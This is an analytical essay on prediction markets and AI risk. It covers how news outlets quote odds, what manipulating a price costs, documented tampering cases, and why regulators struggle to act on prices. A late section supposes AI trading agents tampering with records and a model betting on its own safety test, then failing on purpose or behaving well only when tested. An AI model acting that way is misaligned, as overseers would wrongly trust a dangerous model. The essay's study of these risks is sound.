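Newspapers quoted betting odds long before electronic markets existed. "All eyes are fixed on the betting market now," The Washington Post wrote in November 1905, in a passage reprinted by Free Systems. The odds disappeared from political coverage for decades and have now returned through contracts between prediction markets and news companies. Kalshi announced partnerships with CNN on December 2, 2025, and with CNBC two days later. In January 2026, Polymarket announced an exclusive arrangement with Dow Jones that covers The Wall Street Journal,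 Barron's and MarketWatch. Fox agreed in March to use Kalshi's forecasts across its news channels and its streaming service.

Reporters at these outlets no longer have to look for a price, which makes it easier to quote the odds on subjects with busy markets, but not on others. Free Systems advises broadcasters to ignore thinly traded markets because they are inaccurate and cheap to manipulate. The advice is sound, but broadcasters who followed it would ignore nearly every current contract on AI safety.

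Prices also reach readers without any partnership. On October 10, 2026, Polymarket posted on X that there was a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month. The same day, the investing site 24/7 Wall St. turned the post into a news item, *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). The item called the figure "far too high for investors with exposure to AI infrastructure to ignore" and discussed the effect on suppliers of chips and power. It did not give the contract's wording or the amount traded, so readers couldn't tell whether a one-week halt would count, or whether the 40% came from thousands of traders or a handful. It also gave no reason why a company might want to stop training.

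### Which price moves reporters quote

In *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) measured how often price moves lead to news. They matched 173.7 million Polymarket trades from 2024 and 2025 with 6,990 English-language articles that mentioned prediction markets. A language model picked out 1,582 sentences that quoted odds, and two people checked a sample of its work. The researchers could tie 918 of those sentences to a particular market.

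They then looked for what they call dislocations, which are price moves of at least five percentage points during a burst of one-sided trading. The imbalance between buying and selling had to be among the top 10% for that market over the previous 30 days. They found 44,976 dislocations after excluding the last 48 hours before settlement, when prices naturally run toward 0 or 100. To see whether reporters responded, they compared the share of possibly relevant articles that quoted a market's odds in weeks with a dislocation to the share in ordinary weeks for the same market.

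That share was about 33% higher after a dislocation. It roughly doubled for sport and rose by about 46% for politics and 42% for finance. In technology, the category closest to AI, it was 27% higher in 2024 but 9% lower in 2025. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that reporters already cover product announcements directly and so have little use for the odds on them. An AI safety warning would often involve no announcement to cover, so the technology result may not apply to it.

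Prior trading volume was the best predictor of whether reporters cited a market, though the researchers had expected the size of the price move to matter most. An increase of one standard deviation in prior trading went with 84% higher odds that a reporter would quote the price within three days, compared with 17% higher odds for the same increase in the size of the move. A thinly traded contract on an AI accident could therefore double in price without reporters noticing, while a small change in a presidential race makes the news.

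The 33% increase does not show that prices cause coverage, because a court ruling or a debate can move traders and reporters at the same time, and Ibrahim and Zaki say their design cannot rule that out. About three quarters of the first citations came after the price move, but roughly a quarter fell on the same day and may have come before it. When they removed the same-day citations, the increase was still 27%. Their articles are all in English and come from a keyword search that misses coverage behind paywalls. Nearly all of the data also predates the partnerships, which could make reporters quote prices more often whether or not the prices have moved.

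### What it costs to get a price quoted

Ibrahim and Zaki also estimated what it would cost to move a price by five points and have the move reported. They first measured how far each market's price usually shifted for each dollar of net buying, and from this worked out the amount that goes with a five-point move. Then they divided by the share of moves that reporters quoted within a week:

dollars per quoted move = cost of a five-point move ÷ share of moves quoted

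Moving a market in the least-traded fifth cost $5,171, and reporters quoted 0.55% of those moves, so the cost per quoted move was about $930,000. Someone choosing these markets at random would have to move about 180 of them to get one into the news. In the most-traded fifth, moving a market cost $56,927 and reporters quoted 6.93% of the moves, so the cost per quoted move was about $820,000. This cost was between about $0.7 million and $1.0 million in all five groups, because markets that were cheaper to move got proportionally less coverage. The cost per quoted move varied much more by subject.

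| Subject | Cost of a five-point move | Moves quoted within a week | Dollars per quoted move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | $7,020 | 2.39% | $293,000 |
| Finance | $22,363 | 5.57% | $401,000 |
| Politics | $15,766 | 3.47% | $455,000 |
| Crypto | $23,048 | 2.19% | $1.05 million |
| Technology | $8,228 | 0.68% | $1.20 million |
| Sport | $41,014 | 0.74% | $5.58 million |

These figures are rough because Ibrahim and Zaki could measure the cost for only 43% of the contracts they examined, and they used completed trades because past order books were not available. They also point out that the buyer can resell the contracts, so the real cost is only a fraction of the amount in the table. The sum would put off most people, but campaigns, industry groups and governments often spend more on less credible publicity.

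An AI developer might pay much less still. The calculation assumes that the buyer moves a price and then waits for a reporter to notice, but a developer's press office can send the number to reporters. Moving the price in a technology market costs about $8,000. Even if other traders later corrected the price, the article would stay online, since newspapers don't usually publish a correction when the odds move back.

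### Do voters follow the odds?

A quoted probability matters more if it changes what people do. In a bandwagon effect, people support a candidate because that candidate seems to be winning, which would make a false price partly come true. In the opposite, a complacency effect, supporters of the likely winner stay at home, which would make even an accurate price less accurate.

Experiments have found that telling voters a race is close has little effect on turnout. A Free Systems essay describes a race for the Massachusetts legislature that ended in an exact tie. Before the rerun, the political scientists Enos and Fowler told a random group of voters that a single vote had decided the earlier election, and turnout barely changed. In larger experiments, Gerber and colleagues showed voters different poll results, which changed how close they thought the race was but not whether they voted. In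 Swiss referendums, heavily publicized close polls seem to have raised turnout by a few percentage points. The essay's author receives consulting income from an investor in Kalshi, but other researchers ran the experiments.

These studies all measured turnout, so they are better evidence against the complacency effect than against the bandwagon effect. They also concern voters, most of whom have settled loyalties. The people who decide how to respond to an AI risk are a much smaller group of officials, executives and investors, and many of them watch each other closely.

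### A price as a focal point

Nechepurenko argues that prices have the most effect on this smaller kind of audience. The argument uses the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, an option that people settle on because each expects the others to do the same. Many people may privately doubt that a candidate can win, but none wants to be the first to say so. From a public price, each learns that others share the doubt and that those others now know this too.

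The main political example is Joe Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 presidential race. Polymarket's odds that he would drop out rose from about 19% before his June 27 debate with Donald Trump to 33% during it and about 50% by the next day. Donors, reporters and party officials could then respond to the odds as well as the debate, so it is impossible to say what they would have done without the market. Nechepurenko accepts this and calls the size of the effect an open question.

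Interest rates are a stronger case because the people who read the price also act on it. After a bad inflation report in April 2024, the probability of a June rate cut implied by futures prices fell from about 50% to 19.4% in a day. Traders and firms adjusted their plans to the new figure before the Federal Reserve made its decision, but the figure did not determine that decision.

Something similar could happen with an AI risk. Suppose regulators in five countries each suspect that a new model is dangerous, but none wants to be the only one to demand a delay. If a well-known contract on a serious incident rises from 5 cents to 30, each regulator knows that the others have seen it, and a joint request becomes easier to propose. If the price stays at 5 cents, a joint request can become harder to propose, because any regulator who still wants a delay has to explain to the other four why the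 market is wrong. Nobody has tested either effect on AI regulators, so this is only a plausible extension of the argument.

The alarm could also prevent the incident it predicted. If the regulators obtain the delay and the developer fixes the problem, no incident happens and the people who bought at 30 cents lose their money. Anyone checking the market's record afterward would count a false alarm.

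### The case for quoting a number

Supporters of event markets would reply that public attention is already badly distorted. Pundits rarely face consequences for being wrong, and a frightening claim about AI can spread for days without anyone attaching a probability to it. A market price gives readers something to compare the claim with. Prices can challenge complacency as well as panic, as the odds did before the American strikes on Iran in June 2025. Free Systems adds that opinion polls are getting less reliable because few people answer them and pollsters struggle to detect replies written by AI.

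Mancino and colleagues found some evidence that Polymarket's money goes to informative markets, not just popular ones. They looked at prices a week before settlement in 679 of its most-traded markets. In 515 of them, which had 68% of the money, the price was within 25 cents of the final value, and the average error in that group was about 3 cents.

But the test favors questions whose answers are fairly clear. A contract that stays at 3 cents and pays nothing passes easily, as it does under Polymarket's own accuracy measure. The failures included the contract on whether Khamenei would be out of office by February 28, which traded at 1.9% a week before it paid out. At that point, a commentator could have accurately quoted the price to reassure people.

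Reporters also tend to treat low prices as more reliable than they are. On the day of the item about Anthropic, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) presented a 6% price as a 94% chance that "the AI trade holds through December". This article also left out the contract's wording, so readers could not know what would count as a bubble bursting. Shares in AI companies could fall a long way without meeting the definition.

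### A warning at 3%, and a warning with no price

Suppose an evaluator warns that a new model could cause a serious incident, and the contract on such an incident trades at 3 cents. An official who had put the chance at 10% for the next three months has to decide how far the price should change that estimate. The answer depends on how often the price would have risen if an incident were coming. Suppose it rises before half of all incidents, and also rises in one quiet period out of ten. Given that it hasn't risen, the chance of an incident is

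(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.058

So the official should lower the estimate from 10% to about 6%, not to 3%. If the people who know about incidents never trade, the price rises no more often before an incident than at other times, and the estimate should stay at 10%. A low price is good evidence of safety only if informed people would have pushed it up when they saw danger. Kalshi's AI pause contract had $4 of trading in a day, which gives little reason to think they would.

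The evaluator would probably find this hard to explain in a television interview. Citing the market's 3% price takes a few seconds, while the reply has to cover thin trading, secrecy and the wording of the contract. A developer that wanted to play down the warning could quote the price without having to manipulate anything.

If editors get used to putting odds beside every forecast, a warning about a danger that has no contract may look like mere opinion. Nobody has measured whether this happens. Ibrahim and Zaki collected only articles that mention prediction markets, so their data don't include stories that reporters dropped because there was no price to cite. For now, most AI warnings reach the public without odds, and some get plenty of coverage.

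The evaluator's supporters could cheaply sponsor a contract using Hanson's automatic market maker, and a new market sometimes draws attention to its subject, as the Manifold market on the extinction statement did among that site's users. But reporters rarely quote obscure markets, and a price that a few dollars can move would deserve little attention anyway. Goodell Ugalde, in *How Markets Price Reality*, proposes that governments pay for public forecasting that doesn't rely on betting. These forecasters could estimate the probability of a danger that no venue lists and publish their reasons, which would give reporters something to check.

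## Would traders cause events, or falsify the record of them, to collect?

Pushing a contract's price up or down doesn't change the event it covers. But a trader who holds contracts can also make them pay out by changing the event, which is outcome manipulation, or by changing the source used to settle them, which is record tampering. Either would hurt AI oversight more than a misleading price does, because a deliberate accident does real harm and regulators rely on the same incident reports and test results that would settle the contracts.

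### When interfering pays

Suppose a trader holds *n* YES contracts, each worth $1 if the event happens, and could do something that raises the chance of payment from *p* to *p′*. The act costs *c*. With probability *d*, somebody catches the trader, who then suffers a punishment as bad as losing *F* dollars. On average, the act pays when

*n* × (*p′* − *p*) > *c* + *d* × *F*

The price a trader paid for the contracts doesn't affect whether it is worth causing the event or falsifying the record, because that money is gone either way. The price matters earlier, when the trader decides whether to buy.

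Suppose an engineer at an AI company could let a risky test run on, raising the chance of a reportable incident from 5% to 25%. Doing so costs nothing. The engineer sees a 2% chance that the company will find out, and regards the resulting loss of career and liberty as equivalent to losing $500,000. The expected punishment is then $10,000, so the engineer needs more than 50,000 contracts, each paying $1 if the incident occurs, for the act to be worthwhile.

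Liquidity determines whether the engineer can buy enough contracts. In the charity's sponsored market, with *b* at $10,000, buying from 5 cents up to 25 cents yields only about 18,500 contracts, and the scheme earns an average of $2,250 before any punishment. With *b* at $100,000, it earns about $22,500, more than twice the expected punishment. A larger subsidy therefore makes the price harder to push and rewards informed traders better, but it also makes sabotage more profitable.

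People who hold NO contracts can profit by preventing the event, so a market could in principle pay for safety work. But when an event is unlikely, causing it is much more profitable than preventing it. If the chance of an incident is 5%, someone with 1,000 YES contracts gains $950 by making it certain, while someone with 1,000 NO contracts gains $50 by making it impossible. The gap is widest for rare disasters, the events AI overseers would most like to have priced.

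The condition applies to the event and to the record separately, and a trader who could change either will choose whichever is easier. A web form and a convincing email might be enough to get a false or exaggerated report into a database of AI incidents, whereas causing an AI accident takes access, skill and a willingness to hurt people.

### Bets as bounties

The idea that a bet could pay for a killing is older than today's markets. In his 1995–96 essay *Assassination Politics*, Jim Bell imagined an organization that would collect donations against the names of people its supporters wanted dead. Anyone could send in an encrypted guess at the date of a named person's death, with some untraceable digital cash to discourage random guessing. A correct guess would win the donations, and the surest way to guess correctly would be to kill the person on that date. Because the organization would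 pay for a prediction and not for a murder, prosecutors would find it harder to hold anyone responsible.

In 2013 a self-described crypto-anarchist opened a website that offered bitcoin bounties for the deaths of Barack Obama, the central banker Ben Bernanke and others. Obama and Bernanke are still alive, and somebody cashed out the site's bitcoins in 2018. This is only mildly reassuring, because a killer had little reason to trust an anonymous website to pay.

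An ordinary event market can create a bounty without anyone openly offering one. Someone who wants an AI laboratory to have an accident could stake $95,000 on NO at 95 cents. Whoever takes the other side would pay $5,000 for 100,000 YES contracts and collect $100,000 if the accident happens. The person who funded the reward would appear to trust the laboratory. A developer that holds down the YES price on its own next incident to look safe also unintentionally increases the reward for sabotage.

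Fear of such bounties ended a US government experiment in 2003. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, had been developing the Policy Analysis Market since 2001. The agency expected about 10,000 users to trade contracts on the politics of Middle Eastern countries and on the welfare of the United States. On July 28, 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan said at a press conference that people would be able to trade on assassinations, coups and terrorist attacks. Wyden called the idea a "federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism." The Pentagon canceled the project within a day.

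Hanson, whose work had helped inspire the market, replied that the senators had judged it by the background images on its website. The site showed faint sample screens behind the text, and on two of them a designer had filled less than 2% of the area with colorful examples of possible contracts, including the assassination of Yasser Arafat and the overthrow of the king of Jordan. Hanson's reply is fair about the main contracts. But the design also allowed special contracts on urgent concerns, and a private firm that planned to revive the market promised to leave out violent events.

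Supporters of event markets also argue that critics should weigh the sabotage a market actually causes against the value of its information, and that good design can reduce the sabotage. Because of the cancellation, nobody could make that comparison for the Middle East. The profit condition suggests that the senators were worried about the wrong people. A faction able to overthrow a king has far more at stake than it could win from 10,000 traders, so a bet would hardly affect its decision, but the same bet might well tempt a bodyguard with debts.

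The bets placed before real military action that have drawn prosecutors' attention involve the use of secret information rather than attempts to cause an event for the payout. *Israeli soldier and citizen accused of using classified information to bet* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Israel has indicted a reserve soldier and a civilian on suspicion of using classified information to bet on military operations.

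### Pushing Bitcoin over the line

The strongest evidence that traders will change an outcome to collect comes from a contract on the price of Bitcoin. On February 12, 2026, Polymarket began offering a new one every five minutes, around the clock. It pays $1 if Bitcoin finishes the five minutes at or above its starting price, and nothing otherwise. If Bitcoin is a few dollars below that price with seconds to go, a holder can buy Bitcoin to push it back up to the starting price and collect.

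Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, derive a version of the profit condition for this trade. The trader profits if the contract's expected payout rises by more than the premium the trader pays for Bitcoin, whose price tends to fall back afterward. The condition has no term for punishment. When the price has already moved the right way, the trader does nothing, because the contract will probably pay anyway. The more Bitcoin dealers expect manipulation in the closing seconds, the less they treat a late purchase as evidence of news, and the less they raise their prices in response. So the trader in the model makes the most money by manipulating only some of the time.

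Traders appear to push the price of Bitcoin to win five-minute contracts on Polymarket, even though the Bitcoin market looks much too big for this to work. In the median five-minute window, traders exchanged about 105,000 contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. After the contract launched, net buying or selling on Binance in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50%. In the 6% of windows where the contract stood near even odds just before the close, so that a push was most likely to decide it, the increase was 3.9 times as large as in the rest. Within ten seconds, the price gave back about a quarter of its move in the near-even windows and a tenth in the others, whereas a move caused by real news would have lasted.

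Dai and colleagues then singled out the tenth of windows, about 1,600, with the heaviest last-second trading relative to the rest of the window. When that trading ran against a side the market had given a 90 to 100% chance, the favored side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. The suspect windows were more common at night and on weekends, when fewer people trade Bitcoin and moving the price costs less. Of the roughly 243,000 accounts that traded the contract, Dai and colleagues identified 821 as likely manipulators. In the suspect windows, those accounts made $8.2 million and small traders lost $7.6 million. In the other windows, the 821 accounts broke even.

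Some of this pattern would appear without any manipulation. Real news in the last ten seconds would also bring heavy trading and overturn a near-certain bet. Dai and colleagues chose the 821 accounts for having made money in the suspect windows, so a few were probably just lucky. A dealer who has sold the contract might also buy Bitcoin to offset the risk. Dai and colleagues answer that a dealer has almost nothing left to offset once one side is 90% certain, and would hedge gradually over the five minutes, not in a burst at the end.

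A rule change makes the innocent explanations harder to believe. In August 2026 Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price instead of a single one, and from August 14 the average covered the last 60 seconds. A push in the final ten seconds now moves the settlement price by only a sixth as much. In the 79 days before the change, 921 accounts fitted the definition of a manipulator and made $7.4 million in the suspect windows. Over an equally long period afterward, they made $8,000. Longer contracts also seem to deter manipulation. On Polymarket's fifteen-minute version, which used the single price until August, last-second trading rose by only about 7%, and Dai and colleagues detected no effect on the price.

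Most numbers about AI are easier to move than the price of Bitcoin, so the result is a bad sign for contracts on them. But the Bitcoin traders had 288 chances a day to practice, and their trades looked like ordinary business and carried little risk of arrest. Someone who wanted to profit by causing an accident at an AI laboratory would probably get only one chance and would have to commit an obvious crime.

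### The Paris thermometer

Traders can't heat a city to win a bet, but they could heat the thermometer that settles it. Polymarket used to settle its contracts on Paris's daily high temperature using readings from one weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport. On April 15, 2026, that station recorded 18.8°C in the late afternoon, and then its readings began to fall. In the evening the reading jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while the humidity plunged, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). A spike on the evening of April 6 had also set that day's high.

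A trader staked $119 on the April 15 result and made a profit of $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). Those figures imply a price of just over half a cent a contract, so other traders gave the result about one chance in 180. For someone willing to interfere, *n* was about 21,500 contracts and *p′* − *p* was nearly 1. They would have needed to go to the airport with a heat source, such as the lighter or battery-powered hair dryer that weather enthusiasts suggested.

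The evidence of tampering is strong, but nobody has publicly linked it to the person who won the bet. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station nearby recorded the spike, and that the winning bet was 20 times the trader's usual size. The trader deleted the account after meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. France's weather service, Météo-France, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police alleging tampering with an automated data system. No arrest or charge was publicly known by early December 2026. Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* (2026) puts the winnings from the two spikes at around $34,000 and says there is no indication that Polymarket made anyone return the money.

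Pilots and air traffic controllers use the same readings for takeoffs, landings and the choice of runway. A false reading "can be dangerous," the meteorologist Ruben Hallali told Insurance Journal. The profit condition includes only the trader's own gains and losses, so heating a sensor for $21,000 can still be worthwhile to the trader even if it endangers flights.

Other people's financial interest in the readings also helped expose the tampering. Hallali's company certifies insurance policies that pay out when the weather meets stated conditions, so he was watching the station closely and reported the odd data. Traders in a French weather forum spotted it too. Betting on a record can therefore give more people a reason to check it, although in Paris they reported the problem only after the heat had raised the readings. On April 19 Polymarket switched to a weather station at Le Bourget,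 another Paris airport, so the contracts still depend on a single site.

### The reporter and the missile

When a market is settled by a person's account of events, traders can pressure that person. On March 10, 2026, Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had landed in open ground outside the city of Beit Shemesh and hurt nobody. Bettors had wagered more than $14 million on Polymarket on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. The market's rules didn't count missiles that Israel intercepted, even if the pieces did damage in Israel. People who had bet on NO therefore wanted Fabian to write that the explosion came from falling debris.

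*Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026) describes how bettors pressed Fabian to change a story. Strangers emailed him to ask for a correction. Someone forged a reply in which he seemed to agree to one, and the image spread online. A journalist at another outlet passed on an acquaintance's request to change the story, and learned that the acquaintance had money on the outcome. The acquaintance offered the journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian. A man calling himself Haim then sent messages that mentioned Fabian's neighborhood and parents, and wrote that if the report cost the bettors $900,000, "we will invest no less than that to finish you."

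Fabian went to the police and did not change the report. The Washington Post reviewed a message giving him 90 minutes "to update the lie," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved and would pass their details to the authorities. As with the Paris sensor, no arrest was publicly known by early December.

If Haim's $900,000 was real, raising the chance of a favorable settlement by five percentage points was worth $45,000 to the bettors, and sending messages cost them nothing. The argument over settlement also drew more than $7 million in follow-up bets, NDTV (2026) reported, which gave more people a financial interest in how a reporter described the explosion.

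Fabian worries that other journalists might accept a share of the winnings. If one did, the public would probably never hear of it, because neither side would have any reason to talk and the only visible result would be a small correction. The known cases are a poor guide to how common such bribes are, because failed threats lead to police reports and newspaper articles.

### What traders could do to the AI record

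Benchmark scores, incident reports and evaluators' verdicts would settle most contracts on AI risk, and overseers use the same evidence to notice and judge that risk. The contracts would give strangers a financial reason to interfere with that evidence.

Benchmark scores are the easiest to nudge without doing anything that looks like fraud. A model's score usually varies a little between runs. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a model passes 60% on some test by December 31, and the model has a one in three chance of doing so on each run. Someone who runs the test five times and publishes only the best result raises the chance to 87%. For a trader with 10,000 YES contracts, that adds about $5,350 to the expected payout, for the cost of some computing time. A more determined trader with access to the answers could leak them to a place where developers collect training data. Later models would score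 higher, the trader would win, and regulators would lose a working test.

Kalshi's weekly contracts on which AI is best settle on user votes at Arena, so a trader could try to recruit voters. Skewing a ranking that experts already distrust would do the public little harm, but the harm would be greater if a regulator used such a score to decide which models need closer inspection.

The contract on a developer reporting a serious incident before July 1 creates incentives both to exaggerate incidents and to delay reporting them. An engineer holding YES gains by labeling a modest fault "serious," while a manager holding NO gains by sending a report on July 2 instead of June 30. The manager damages nothing, but a regulator may lose two days in which it could have warned other developers. Small changes like these would also make it harder to tell whether incidents were becoming more common or more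 severe.

An evaluator who writes a verdict would be in much the same position as Fabian. A handful of people write each verdict, strangers can find their names, and one adjective may decide which bettors get paid. Bettors could try to bribe or threaten them. An evaluator who reported an attempted bribe might also worry that the developer would use the report as a reason to restrict access.

The remedy for the Bitcoin contract would be hard to copy for contracts on model evaluations. Polymarket could average the price because Bitcoin has a price every second, but an evaluator may test a new model once, in the few weeks before its release, and publish a single judgment. Outsiders also often have no second set of tests on an unreleased model to compare with the first, as Paris had other thermometers to compare with the suspect one.

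For now the rewards are tiny. Kalshi's AI pause contract, which settles on reporting by The New York Times, had drawn about $27,000 at most, too little to make threatening an editor worthwhile. Traders had bet $14 million on the missile Fabian reported on. If an AI contract became popular enough for officials to take its price seriously, it would also attract the kind of people who threatened Fabian.

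### Why there is so little sabotage in the stock market

Defenders of event markets reply that ordinary financial markets have long offered similar rewards. Someone can short a company's shares, meaning borrow and sell them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply, and then poison the company's products or burn down its warehouse. People very rarely do this, because most don't want to hurt anyone, the penalties are severe, and investigators know to ask who profited. A rare exception came in 2017, when a man bombed the team bus of the football club Borussia Dortmund after betting on a fall in its shares.

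The argument is convincing when the saboteur is wealthy. If a listed AI developer's shares would fall 5% on news of a serious incident, someone who shorts $20 million of them would make $1 million. The charity's incident contract, with *b* at $10,000, would pay at most about $30,000 to someone who started buying at 5 cents, which adds almost nothing to the existing temptation.

Event contracts add more to the incentive for sabotage when the saboteur has little money. A $1,000 short sale gains $50 if the shares fall 5%. If enough people are selling at 5 cents, the same $1,000 buys 20,000 YES contracts on an incident and gains $19,000 when it happens. Share options narrow the gap, since they can pay many times their cost when a price falls sharply. But a saboteur who uses shares or options has to do enough damage to change investors' view of an entire company, whereas the payout on an event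 contract can depend on one reading or one word.

Sport is a closer comparison, because many sports bets depend on what one person does. Jontay Porter, a Toronto Raptors basketball player, and his associates bet that he would get fewer than 4.5 rebounds in a game. He claimed an injury and left early, which kept him below that number. A betting site caught the scheme because the bets were so large. Similar scandals have occurred in tennis, cricket and other sports, even though athletes risk their careers.

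Stockbrokers also have to know who their customers are, but the Paris trader used an anonymous account on Polymarket's overseas exchange, which American regulators don't supervise. Anonymity lowers *d*, the chance of getting caught, and companies can't remove that advantage by checking on their own staff.

The stock market's history is therefore good evidence that incident contracts would cause few deliberate AI disasters, at least while the contracts remain small. It is much weaker evidence that traders would leave test scores, dates and the wording of reports alone, because interfering with those takes little effort and the person doing it can easily believe that nobody gets hurt.

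### Traders that can act for themselves

So far, the profit condition has been applied to a person with limited time and a fear of prison. An AI agent that can trade can often also do other things, such as send emails, fill in forms, run tests or break into computers, and this changes both sides of the condition.

If every future event had a contract, most contracts would be obscure, and their small stakes would deter human cheats but do little to deter cheap software. A person wouldn't spend a day falsifying a record to win $50, but a software agent that did the same job for $2 would clear $48, and its owner could have it try the same thing in a thousand markets.

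Punishment would also deter less. Police seldom pursue a $50 fraud, and nobody can imprison a software agent. The owner could go to prison, but an owner who had only told the agent to make money might plausibly, and perhaps truthfully, deny knowing how it did so. An agent searching for profitable actions could find that tampering is one, and choose it unless its training or instructions ruled it out.

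The same software would make records easier to protect. A program that compared every airport thermometer with its neighbors could have flagged the Paris spike within minutes and delayed the payout. This works best where independent readings exist, as they do for weather and asset prices. The program couldn't check a single evaluator's finding about a single model this way, because there would be no other finding to compare it with.

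A model might bet on its own evaluation. Suppose a contract pays if a named model fails a safety test, and copies of that model manage trading accounts for customers. The copies could bet on failure, and the model could easily fail on purpose. They could also bet that it will pass, and the model could behave well only for the test. That would be worse, because overseers would then believe that a dangerous model was safe. Both schemes require the copy taking the test to know or guess that another copy holds the bet, and to care about winning it. This is speculative for now, but an evaluator could reasonably ask whether a model has access to trading accounts before testing it, as a sports league asks about its players' bets.

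## Could officials act on market prices, or let markets decide?

Even if nobody has manipulated a price or tampered with the record that settles it, officials will find the price hard to act on, because traders try to anticipate what officials will do. Suppose a new AI model has a 40% chance of causing a serious incident if nobody acts, and a 5% chance if the regulator orders a fix. The regulator announces that it will order the fix whenever the incident contract trades above 30 cents.

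Traders who know the danger might start at 40 cents. At that price the regulator acts, the chance of an incident falls to 5%, and anyone who paid 40 cents loses 35 cents a contract on average. So traders sell, and the price falls toward 5 cents. At 5 cents the regulator does nothing, so the chance returns to 40% and the contract is worth 40 cents. No price matches the contract's value, because the contract is worth 5 cents at any price above 30 cents and 40 cents at any price of 30 cents or below.

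The regulator could respond more gradually, ordering a fix with a probability equal to the price, so that at 20 cents it acts one time in five. The price then settles at about 30 cents, because a 30% chance of a fix leaves the risk of an incident at about 30%. But the regulator would take no action on a model with a 40% risk seven times out of ten. The price would also understate differences in danger. A model with twice the risk, 80% without a fix and 10% with one, would trade at only 47 cents.

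### What bank supervisors can learn from a price

Bank supervisors in the United States already use the prices of banks' shares and debt to help judge a bank's health. Some economists want banks to issue debt regularly, partly to give supervisors a price to watch. In *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (2009), Bond, Goldstein and Prescott modeled a supervisor who tries to learn from a price that reflects the supervisor's expected response.

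Suppose that stepping in adds $20 million to a bank's value, and the supervisor thinks this is worth doing only if the bank would otherwise be worth less than $100 million. Traders know the bank's condition. A sound bank worth $110 million without help trades at $110 million. A weak bank worth $90 million without help also trades at $110 million, because traders expect the supervisor to step in. A supervisor who sees only the price can't tell the two banks apart.

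The supervisor's own inspections can tell the two banks apart if they are accurate enough. If their estimates are never off by more than $8 million, the weak bank's estimate can't exceed $98 million and the sound bank's can't fall below $102 million, so the price and the inspection together identify the bank. If the errors can reach $15 million, an estimate of $100 million fits both banks. The supervisor then has to treat them alike, which changes what one of them is worth, so they can't share a price. No set of prices works in that case. Bond and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown in trading, in which dealers refuse to quote prices because they would lose money.

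Some evidence suggests that real prices behave like this. A 2001 study by DeYoung and others, cited by Bond and colleagues, found that the debt of weaker banks rose in price after an unexpectedly poor examination. The price probably rose because investors expected the supervisor to step in.

An incident contract at 5 cents has the same ambiguity. The price fits a nearly harmless model that the regulator will leave alone, and it also fits the 40% model that traders expect the regulator to fix. A regulator with even rough test results of its own could tell these apart, but one that had cut its testing budget because the market was cheaper could not. So officials are most likely to misread a price when they have no other information, which is also when they are most tempted to rely on it. The theoretical model also assumes that traders know the bank perfectly, and few traders will know an unreleased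 AI model that well.

### Remedies short of refunds

Bond and colleagues found that a supervisor can avoid some mistakes by watching share and debt prices together, or by publishing its own estimate before trading starts. Neither method helps a supervisor whose information is poor. Publishing could make that information worse, because a bank that expects publication may give inspectors less access. This risk is greater for AI evaluators, who often can test models only with the developer's permission.

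Committing in advance to a rule based on the price doesn't solve the problem either. A supervisor who does so will make the wrong decision for a range of banks at least as wide as the benefit of stepping in, which is $20 million in the example. But the rule does keep the market open when the supervisor knows very little.

In theory, the best remedy is a second event contract that pays $1 if the supervisor steps in. For AI, an incident contract at 5 cents and a "regulator orders a fix" contract near a dollar would mean that the AI model is dangerous and traders expect a response. If both were near 5 cents, the AI model would be close to harmless. In the theoretical model, the two prices together lead the supervisor to the right decision, however poor its own information is. Futures on the Federal Reserve's interest rate already serve this purpose for monetary policy. The second contract requires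 an action that outsiders can see and verify. A formal recall order would qualify, but a private phone call after which the developer quietly changes the AI model would not.

### A warning that works may not pay

The prospect of a response also affects whether traders bother to warn anyone. Suppose the incident contract trades at 10 cents and one trader learns that the risk is really 40%. If the regulator ignores prices, the trader gains 30 cents a contract on average. If the regulator notices the price rise and orders the fix, the contract is worth 5 cents and the trader loses 5. With *a* as the chance that the regulator responds, the average profit is

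0.40 − 0.35*a* − 0.10

which falls to zero when *a* is about 86%. In *Government intervention and information aggregation* (2014), Bond and Goldstein analyze this effect. A government that learns from prices when it corrects a problem can reduce speculators' incentive to trade on what they know, and so make the prices less informative.

An engineer who cares about the danger might buy anyway and accept the loss, but most traders and nearly all trading software would not. An incident market could therefore lose its best-informed traders as regulators began to take it seriously.

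### Contracts with a refund

The usual answer is the conditional contract, which is valid only if officials make a specified decision. Otherwise, traders get their money back. The venue would offer one contract on whether an incident will happen if the regulator orders the fix, and another on whether one will happen if it doesn't. These can trade at 5 and 40 cents whatever traders expect the regulator to do, and the regulator can compare the prices before deciding.

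Hanson's slides in *Conditional Markets* show how to build the refund into the contracts, using the example of whether moving troops would lead to war. For AI, the venue would take a trader's $10 and issue two vouchers, one worth $10 if the regulator orders the fix and one worth $10 if it doesn't. This is safe for the venue because exactly one voucher will pay. The trader spends the "no fix" voucher on 25 "no fix" incident contracts at 40 cents each. If the regulator orders the fix, those contracts are void, but the other voucher pays $10. If it doesn't, the trader collects $25 if an incident happens and nothing otherwise. The trader can also use the "fix" voucher to bet on what would happen after a fix, so the same $10 supports a bet in both markets.

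Refunds also stop the trader from losing money when the regulator acts, but the trader doesn't profit either. Someone who buys the "no fix" contract at 10 cents, knowing it is worth 40, gains 30 cents on average if the regulator does nothing and only gets the 10 cents back if it acts. If the regulator acts nine times in ten, the average profit is 3 cents, and the trader's money might be tied up for months to earn it.

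### Futarchy, step by step

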